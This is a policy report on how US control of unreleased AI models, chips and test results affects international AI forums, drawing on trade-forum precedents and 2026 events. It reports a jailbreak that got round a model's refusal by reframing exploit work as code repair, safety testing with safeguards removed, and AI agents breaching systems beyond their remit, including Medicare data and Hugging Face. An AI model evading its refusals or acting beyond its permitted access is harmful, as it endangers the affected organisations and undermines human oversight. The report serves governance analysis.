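The American threat to leave was credible, but the United States also had reasons to settle. NALC, the American letter carriers' union, opposed leaving because it would have endangered $2.6 billion in international mail revenue, on which the Postal Service made about $600 million. Other countries could also raise their rates for American mail under the new rules.

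### Whether accommodation counts as success

Defenders of accommodation compare it with what would have happened without it. Bruegel argues that the minimum tax could have unravelled without the January 2026 deal, noting that it depends on common forms, exchanges of information and peer reviews that no country can run alone. The postal union kept a single worldwide network. In both cases the other countries made concessions, but they probably gave up less than they would have lost if the forum had broken up.

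In the invented example, each smaller state loses 6 if the leader leaves, and a leader with a burden of 16 loses 1 by staying. If the others reduce that burden to 14, the leader gains 1 by staying, so it stays. Each smaller state is then better off than if the leader had left, as long as it gives up less than 6 in the concession.

The case against accommodation follows from the same numbers. A leader that knows how much the others would lose if it left can keep demanding concessions until they have given up almost all of the 6. It can do this even if the original rules suited it well, because the others cannot easily tell a real grievance from a bluff. Giving way once may also encourage other large states to threaten to leave.

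Events after each deal offer some support for this worry. Even after the exemption from the minimum tax, the US government has continued to use tariffs and the threat of a retaliatory tax to discourage digital services taxes, which fall heavily on American technology companies, according to Armitage and Perez. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that members asked the OECD in October 2026 for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy. The accommodation will look more like an exchange if the United States takes part in that work and accepts limits on itself, but the critics will have a much stronger case if it threatens again until the others drop the subject.

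The postal evidence is weaker. In August 2025 the United States ended duty-free entry for low-value parcels, and the postal union partly blames that decision for a fall in international traffic, according to ABC Color's *La red postal mundial pierde ingresos, afectada por las tensiones comerciales* (2026). The 2019 deal kept the United States in the union but did not restrain its customs policy. However, the deal never covered customs duties, and the EU has also introduced a charge on small parcels. The United States has not repeated its threat to leave the union over delivery rates.

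There is little sign so far that other states have copied the American method, perhaps because few have a market large enough to make such a threat work. In the postal case, the members also limited the damage by writing the concession as a general rule open to any country with enough mail. The tax exemption is worded generally but had only one beneficiary when it began, so another large country could more easily call it a privilege and demand its own.

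Accommodation therefore helped both arrangements survive. Its effect on their influence depends on whether the concession removed the forum's main function. The postal union still sets terms for delivering mail worldwide, though it now calculates fees differently. The minimum tax still sets a floor where countries collect the money themselves, but it has lost the safeguard that let other countries act when a country and the United States both declined to.

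### Conditions that separate these cases from the failures

The eleven Pacific governments could keep their promises to one another without American help. Japan, for example, could lower its tariff on Canadian beef whatever the United States did. The currency agreement proposed in London in 1933, by contrast, needed the dollar. The League's experts could write model tax treaties without the United States, but they needed its participation to arrange a tariff truce.

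A finished text also helped, but it was not enough by itself, since the charter of the International Trade Organization was finished and still failed. The Pacific governments had a leader in Japan, expected gains from trade among themselves, and rewrote the clause that had made American ratification necessary. WTO members could not get around the American block on appointing judges in this way, so some of them built the interim appeal arrangement instead.

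Other members can accommodate the leading state only if it wants something they can give. Before the postal congress, the United States had named two outcomes it would accept. In the tax talks, it wanted a specific exemption. On the WTO's court, the United States made no proposals in its 2023 paper, so the other members could not be sure that any concession would end the block. *United States Remains in the Universal Postal Union* notes that American withdrawals from several other agreements in the same period, including the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, led to no renegotiation.

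How much the leading state would lose by leaving seems to affect the concessions it can win. The United States risked losing billions in mail revenue by leaving the postal union, and it accepted caps on its rates and a payment to the union. It risked little by rejecting the minimum tax, and other governments feared its retaliation much more than it feared theirs. Voting rules may matter too. The postal congress could vote down the United States' first choice, which pushed both sides towards a compromise. A government that can veto every decision has less need to settle.

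These conditions come from a handful of cases whose outcomes are known, so they work better as questions to ask about other forums than as rules. Governments can also change some of them more easily than others. Members can change a voting rule or an entry clause, as the eleven did after the United States left, but they have far fewer options when the leading state holds something that nobody else can supply.

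## What the host state controls: models, chips and test results

When a leading state leaves a trade body, the other members can usually keep trading with one another. AI forums may be more exposed because some of their safety work needs access to companies' unreleased models. Companies can give that access only while their own government tolerates it, which it may not always do. If all of this is true, a host state can stop a forum's most valuable work without giving up its seat. Access would then be like the essential input in the earlier invented example, without which the other members' contributions are worth little.

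Two episodes in 2026 tested this argument. In June the US government cut off foreigners' access to two American models, and in September it reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

### What early access lets testers do

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered unusually good at finding security flaws. It limited access to 12 technology companies and about 40 other organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, tested the model and published an assessment the following week. Most other European agencies had little contact with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed opening talks with the company.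 The German agency learned something about how the model worked but could not test it.

British ministers immediately cited the test results in the government's 15 April *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned that AI models could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. Other European governments could not check the warning.

Testers also need versions of a model that ordinary customers never get. In a test published on 1 December 2026, the institute turned off the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra and had them try to break into a simulated company network. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than the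 institute intended. With the safeguards on, the models might have refused, and the institute would have learned little about what they could do for an attacker who got round the safeguards.

However, plenty of safety work does not need unreleased models. AISI's listed publications include free testing software, studies of how chatbots persuade people, and tests of models whose weights anyone can download. Early access also gives the institute no power over a release. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, one peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of two later Anthropic models before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister replied that the institute had tested both models and that the government had used the results to advise companies, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

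A forum that lost early access would therefore lose its advance warnings but could keep much of its research on methods.

### The suspension of June 2026

In June a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using the two models in that debate, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The models were off the market for several weeks. The ban also covered foreign employees of American AI companies, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of Financial Times reporting.

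One peer told the Lords that Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, a claim the minister did not address.

The government acted after researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had asked to assess the research, described it publicly. The researchers took code with known or planted flaws and asked the models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and through several manual steps turned the answers into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris argued that removing this ability would make the models worse at repairing software. She said she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so few people could check her description.

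Forty-two security specialists asked the Commerce Department to lift the controls, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. They argued that defenders had lost their best tool while attackers could still use similarly capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese Kimi 2.7. The European Commission objected that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners.

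The order did not stop the British institute's pre-release tests of both models, which were already finished. But it gave the US government a precedent for cutting off allies at very short notice, and it showed Anthropic how much a dispute with its own government could harm the company.

### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved American organisations only. The Financial Times then reported that the UK's AI safety testing institute had not received the model. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not explain the decision, but it said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Some British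 officials suspected that the US government had asked for the restriction.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had "made clear at the time of the release" that no organisation outside the United States had the model, as quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. De Zoete added that the institute still tested some of the world's most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra.

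On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. The senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

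A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Publicly, the British government said only that the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

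The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in a speech in London that his government had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The institute was now testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he answered that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He also said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the newest models.

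| Claim | Who made it | Official confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Financial Times | Yes, in the institute's letter |
| The White House asked two companies to wait for a US review | Politico, from unnamed sources | Only from an unnamed British official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of an American request | Unnamed British officials, as a suspicion | None |
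| The US government reversed its request | The Telegraph | None from the US government, though Narayan described talks with it |
| The institute is testing the latest generation of models | Narayan | Yes, on the record |

The Indian Express points out that Narayan spoke of retaining access because ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. The only model he named as an example is from Google, which Politico did not list among the companies the White House had asked. His speech is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic were free to share new models again.

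The December tests are better evidence for OpenAI, since the company let the institute use its models without safeguards, though perhaps not before their release. It is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. When a member of parliament asked which companies gave the institute early access, Narayan (2026) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that the British government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested.

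### Whether the company or its government decides

Companies also decide who tests their models. Anthropic chose the organisations that received Mythos Preview in April, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio complained that companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks. The institute depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and the British government has negotiated some of its own, such as the *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*. OpenAI has since promised four private evaluators "deep access" to its internal systems, including some unreleased models, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

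This is a fair objection to the idea that the host government controls access, but it only means that a foreign tester needs a willing company as well as a government that does not object. Politico described the September approach as a request, so Anthropic may have been legally free to refuse. But it had good reason to agree, because it had lost its newest models to an export order three months earlier.

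The US government also might not keep withholding models. Both interruptions ended within weeks, and the government gave a security reason each time. A cautious official could have added another such reason, because AISI had itself disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests, which involved Mythos 5.

The official's statement that the policy covered every new frontier model is harder to accept. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, and Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before theirs. The statement can still be accurate if American reviewers saw all three models first, but then the policy had not previously kept British testers out. Either way, the American government made the September change at its own discretion, and Britain had no agreed procedure for contesting it.

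### American test results

The US government's testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American institute that helped found the Network. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government evaluators test models before and after release (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and developers had often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

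The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, with experts from several US agencies. Secrecy can be justified, because a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may itself contain dangerous information. But partner governments may never see the results. The Network gives them no right to see them, since its members promised only to share "as appropriate". Britain, with its close intelligence ties to the United States, probably has a better chance of seeing classified findings than Kenya.

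Partner governments also lack the criteria used in American reviews of AI models, so a government told that a model has passed one cannot tell what standards it met. The Trump administration has declined to publish its security framework for AI, and American groups on the left and right have asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

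The United States and Britain have shared more in the past. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. CAISI's larger role may make such cooperation less useful to the companies, which can now satisfy their own government without sending a model abroad. British officials feared in September that Washington alone would review frontier AI.

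### Chip licences

Export licences for chips give the United States a slower kind of leverage. In 2025 it required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision. Its rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build with American technology. Brookings expects that Washington could respond to an independent effort by middle powers with licence conditions on advanced chips or stricter terms in cloud contracts. Middle powers are already exposed to such restrictions. Japan's Noetra project, for example, which is developing AI models for robots and factories, plans a computing cluster with about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

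Testing needs much less hardware. In the December tests, the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. An institute can afford many such runs without a large cluster of its own, as long as the developer lets it use the model. Chip licences therefore threaten forums mostly indirectly, because a government worried about its chip supply may avoid supporting rules that the US government dislikes.

Chips matter more to a country that wants to build its own models. In the June debate Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, said Britain could train a national model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A national model might protect public services from another suspension, but it would not help anyone find out what an unreleased American model can do.

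Middle powers have some leverage over chips because Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, memory chips and materials that the American industry needs. Brookings advises them not to use these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation, but sees the mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides. Britain has less to offer in exchange for early access to models. Its testers find flaws that developers want to know about, but CAISI and private evaluators can do part of that work.

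### Comparison with trade measures

Each of these powers has a rough equivalent in trade.

| What the host state does | Nearest trade equivalent | Speed | Who is hurt | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks companies to keep unreleased models from foreign testers | Blocking judges at the WTO's court of appeal | Takes effect with the next model, while the WTO block took years | Foreign testers and those who rely on their warnings | None for the model itself |
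| Bars foreigners from released models | An embargo on fuel | Hours or days | Users abroad, the developer and, in June, users at home | Rival models |
| Restricts chip licences | Export limits on a raw material | Months or longer, because installed chips keep working | Foreign buyers and American chipmakers | Stockpiles and weaker chips |
| Keeps test results secret | Failing to report subsidies to the WTO | Immediate and hard to notice | Partner governments | Their own tests, if they have access |

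UK Sovereign AI's *24 months* quotes a British minister's view that access to advanced AI matters as much strategically as access to energy or ammunition. The comparison suits users better than testers, because users can switch suppliers, as a country can when it loses a source of fuel. A company that lost access to Mythos 5 in June could switch to GPT-5.5, but testers who want to know what Mythos 5.1 can do can't substitute another model.

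Keeping models from foreign testers also has few drawbacks for the host state. Exporters lose sales under an embargo, and the June order also took a tool away from security specialists at American companies, who protested. A developer that shuts out a foreign testing institute loses almost no revenue, and few voters notice. The United States has faced more political pressure for blocking the WTO's court, since most members keep raising the subject in public.

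Trade forums have also depended on things that one state controlled, such as the dollar at the London conference of 1933. AI forums are more vulnerable to the host state's withdrawal only where their work requires unreleased models, as joint testing does. An expert panel that reviews published research, or a summit that issues a declaration, can continue without access to those models.

### Two host states

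China gives other governments a second source of models. Its developers publish the weights of many of them, so foreigners can test these without anyone's permission. A second supplier should strengthen a smaller state's bargaining position with the first, but governments may be reluctant to use Chinese models. Lord Tarassenko wanted a British model partly because he thought Britain should not rely on Chinese ones either.

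Rivalry between the host states also makes each more protective of what it controls. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, the US Treasury secretary and the president's science adviser have both called it "stealing" to train on the outputs of American models to copy their abilities. Transformer argues that national security is a better reason to act than theft, because advanced models increasingly look like weapons. A government that sees models as weapons may worry that secrets could leak even from an ally's testing institute.

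The same rivalry can encourage allies to test the other side's models together. In July 2026, the month after the suspension began, the British institute and CAISI published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The United States gave up nothing by taking part in the test, which showed that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability.

A forum would need consent from both the American and Chinese governments to compare the two countries' unreleased models. Leaving China out would remove one possible veto, but the forum could not then tell the American government whether China, its main rival, is observing similar limits.

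### Models that last a few months

Access to a model loses value once a better one comes out, unlike a tariff cut, which keeps its value until a government withdraws it. The institute therefore needed access to each new release, and the company or its government could refuse each time. Between April and October 2026, the institute tested Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, did not test Mythos 5.1, and began testing Gemini 4 Argon.

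A delay can therefore do as much harm as a refusal. If a developer finishes a model eight weeks before release and the US government must review it first, a three-week review leaves British testers five weeks. An eight-week review leaves them none, even though nobody has formally denied them access. The September request, as Politico described it, would only have made the institute wait for the American reviews, so its effect depended on how long those reviews took.

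Results from older models can also mislead. An institute that could test only GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded in December that the simulated network was safe from AI agents. GPT-6 Astra broke in with a median time of 42.6 hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours.

Being unable to test one model does less lasting damage than losing a court. The WTO's court of appeal has been unable to hear cases for seven years, while the open dispute over British access lasted about six weeks. Testers can also study an open-weight model of similar ability later, though by then criminals can download it too. In cyber tests, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

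Staff and test environments remain useful after a model is replaced. The institute built its simulated network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and can test later models on it. If the institute lost access to new models for a year or more, its researchers would have to design tests for abilities they had not seen, and some would probably leave for companies that had the models.

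## Sources of influence that do not depend on the host government

Other governments have four ways to influence American developers without help from the US government. They can set conditions for selling in their markets, accept what companies offer voluntarily, study models whose weights anyone can download, and use the alarm when AI agents cause trouble abroad. Market rules have the most legal force, but so far only voluntary offers have given foreign testers early access to American models. Those offers are also the easiest for the US government to interrupt.

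### Market access and the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The EU can therefore bind an American or Chinese developer that wants European customers without a foreign government's consent. The developer has to document how the model works, inform companies that build products on it and publish a summary of its training material.

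The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models for weaknesses and ways to misuse them, report serious incidents and guard against cyberattacks. The extra duties still apply if the model is published under an open licence, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

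The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can first demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Act lets it require access to do this. In extreme cases it can make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

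The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. Some asked developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In further questions on 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

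The best evidence that the Act affects companies' behaviour is that they report incidents to the Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she also said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report cannot help with incidents the company has not noticed.

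Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, though not tests under real-world conditions, and that some experts conclude it does not apply. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official argued that the rules apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. By late November the Commission had announced no breach or fine, so neither interpretation had been tested.

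The Act probably also gives the EU little influence over a model that its developer does not offer in Europe. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the EU could hardly threaten to take it off the European market. Yet foreign testers most want to see models like this.

Even for models on sale in Europe, the Commission is still building the capacity to check what developers tell it. By May 2026 it had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos without getting access, while OpenAI had offered a cyber model on its own initiative, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. That was before the enforcement powers began, and the Commission has since been setting up its own secure test environments. Campaign groups and researchers point out in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the strictest duties still depend on developers'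 own declarations.

Whether the EU's AI Act protects people outside the EU depends on whether developers apply its requirements everywhere. Many companies did this with the EU's data-protection law, because rebuilding their systems once was cheaper than running two versions. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, describe a disagreement over whether AI companies will do the same. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe, at little cost. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, apply to the model itself, so a separate European version would cost too much. Both views may be right about different duties. A developer can send an incident report to Brussels alone,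 but a safeguard trained into a model protects users everywhere unless the developer makes another version.

Few other markets have binding rules of this kind. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, as of July 2026. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

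The United States can also put pressure on the EU through trade. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. The EU exported roughly €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariff would add about €5 billion in duties, several times the fine in the example above. The EU has already given way to such pressure over the global minimum tax.

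The European Commission still enforces the EU's technology laws, however. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for large online platforms, and in September Google changed how it displays search results, etailment reports. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The Google fine is some evidence against this, but ordering a leading American AI model off the market would be a much bigger confrontation.

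### What companies offer voluntarily

Companies may give foreign governments access, or accept limits, because they want useful test results, public trust or a say in future rules. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They promised to publish what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. But each company sets that level itself, and no one can enforce the promise.

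The Seoul text also gives the host government some say in who tests a company's models. It mentions testing by independent evaluators, by a company's home government and by other bodies that government considers appropriate. A company that keeps a model from British testers at Washington's request can therefore claim to have met its commitments.

Few conflicts between a company's commitments abroad and its own government's demands have become public, so it is hard to know whether a company would defy its government to honour such a commitment. In June Anthropic obeyed a binding order to cut off foreign users, but in September the White House only asked OpenAI and Anthropic to cut off the British institute. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that the companies had to choose between cutting off the institute and displeasing the White House.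 Anthropic appears to have complied, Mint reports, and neither company has publicly refused. This small record suggests that voluntary access lasts only while the host government tolerates it.

Companies have been more willing to disagree with their government in public. On 23 September, the day after Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN General Assembly, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reports that he also wanted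 common testing standards, ways for states to verify one another's commitments and a system for notifying countries about serious incidents.

These appeals help other governments answer the charge that international rules are an attack on American companies. But speeches require little of the companies, and global rules could also serve their interests, since one standard is cheaper to follow than many and would bind their competitors too. Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, but under that promise the company decides how much is necessary. Yoshua Bengio told the same meeting that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, because the companies' choices had created it, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

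Companies can also lobby their own government, but they do not all want the same thing. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body to which developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. He hoped it would be a starting point for international standards. Some officials in the Trump administration liked the idea, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk told the president they opposed it, according to reporter.gr's Greek-language account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

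### Open-weight models as a substitute for access

An evaluator can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the developer or any government. In some ways this is better than the access companies give to closed models. The evaluator can run any number of tests, remove the safeguards, retrain the model and examine its internal activations, and nobody can take the copy away.

The main drawback is that these models lag behind the best ones, by four to seven months in the British institute's cyber tests. An evaluator can still use them to develop tests and to find out whether a hospital's defences would stop an attacker with last spring's best model. But a few months can make a large difference, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the December tests showed.

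Testers who have to wait for an open-weight model also lose most of the warning time. Suppose a developer releases a closed model in January and an open-weight model matches it between May and August. Testers who had the closed model by January could give banks and hospitals at least four to seven months to repair their systems before anyone could download similar abilities. The true gap is longer than the measured one because developers have closed models for some time before releasing them.

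Outsiders who test an open-weight model also learn little about how another company's model tends to behave. Whether an agent leaves its test environment depends on its training and how closely the developer monitors it, and two models with the same test score can differ in both. The OpenAI model that entered an Australian government website in June was a prototype still in training, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Outsiders could not have learned how it would behave by testing a different, public model.

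Open weights are more useful for defence. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council that his staff had relied on a Chinese model in their response because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). A government that lost access to American models could do the same. It would then depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights, which the Chinese government could stop. Earlier copies would still work but become less useful as closed models improved.

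### Incidents that cross borders

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching public health spending got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. Australian law did not require OpenAI to report the breach, and the company sent its notice to a low-level public inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

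An incident like this gives a government a reason to act without having to persuade voters that a future danger is real. Australia ordered a review, and on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. He promised mandatory incident reporting and a regulator that could evaluate models and penalise companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, according to CNA.

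The incidents also led to requests for international action. Australia backed the September appeal for control of frontier AI, which the leaders of Finland and Norway had started, and used the breach to argue for it. Amodei called for a notification system two days after the appeal. Virkkunen has argued that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, and the EU is raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN, Uuk reports. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, a global financial watchdog, told G20 finance ministers that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the financial system. He wanted governments to support safe model releases "on a global basis", according to Seers.

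So far, the legal response has been national or European. The AI Act requires companies to report to EU authorities, and Australia's plan would require them to report to the Australian government. Neither would guarantee that a third country hears about an incident on its territory. A developer whose agent entered systems in several countries might have to meet a different deadline in each, and could choose not to report where no law applied.

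Harm abroad can also make the host government more protective. The White House asked companies to delay British testing while it decided how to handle models that had broken into outside systems. But AI agents have also attacked American websites, so the US government has its own reason to want warnings from other countries.

According to Schwab and colleagues, researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, argue that meaningful global coordination will be feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. The Medicare breach is a poor test of this argument because, although it crossed a border, Albanese described it as minor. A much more damaging incident might change the American position.

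### How far these sources replace the host government

The four sources provide different things, and at different times.

| Source | What other governments can get | When | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU market rules | Documents, incident reports and possibly access for testing | Mostly after a model goes on sale | A developer staying out of the EU, or American trade threats |
| Company commitments | Access and technical help | Sometimes before release | A request from the host government |
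| Open-weight models | Full access to a less capable model | Months after similar closed models | Developers no longer publishing weights |
| Cross-border incidents | Public support for new rules | After the harm | Late disclosure or fading attention |

Together, these sources could replace much of the host government's help with models that have already been released. The EU can demand information about these models, and other governments can test them as customers or study open-weight ones. Before release, foreign testers still depend on developers to grant access voluntarily, because the other three sources offer little at that stage.

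In the earlier invented example, nine smaller states gained from a forum without the leading state only if they kept more than a third of their access to models. A forum that studied released models could probably meet that condition, but one that existed mainly to test unreleased models might not.

The EU could strengthen the companies' position by using its power to evaluate models. If Washington informally asked a developer to withhold a model from European testers, the developer could answer that EU law required it to cooperate with them. This answer would be much weaker against a binding American order, and the developer might then keep the model out of Europe.

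Countries with smaller markets could benefit as well. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. Under such an agreement, Canada or Japan could learn what the EU had found out about an American model, even if its own market were too small for it to demand the information directly.

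## How the AI forums have fared since the United States turned away

None of the six main AI forums had closed by early December 2026, though their influence is harder to establish. Since January 2025 the US government has voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, stopped backing the International AI Safety Report and refused a French plan for a joint testing group in the G7. But it has stayed in the Network and endorsed the declaration of the 2026 summit in New Delhi. The damage to each forum depended more on what it relied on the United States for than on how strongly the United States objected.

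### The Network's new name and narrower task

In December 2025 the Network's members took "safety" out of its name, a change they agreed on at a meeting in San Diego. Britain and the United States had already done the same with their own institutes. The UK government, which became the Network's coordinator, presented the change as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

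The 2024 mission statement included shared ways of interpreting test results and help for countries with less capacity. Since San Diego, the members have concentrated on how to run a test properly. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what they agreed on. Testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, check the transcripts for errors and state how uncertain the results are. They should also consider different languages, because safeguards may work in one and fail in another.

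This is sound advice for testing almost anything. The members did not agree on whether evaluations should use "risk models", theories of how the ability being measured could lead to harm. A risk model for a hacking test might describe how a criminal with no training could use the AI model to shut down a hospital. Some participants pointed out that many evaluations, such as public benchmarks, don't measure risk. But without a risk model, a government can't tell from a model's score whether it should be worried.

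In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it is written for outside evaluators and covers four subjects:

- setting the aims of an evaluation and choosing benchmarks
- keeping results comparable, for instance by using the same model settings and scoring rules
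- capability elicitation, which means working to get the best performance a model can give
- running the tests, keeping logs and fixing common faults

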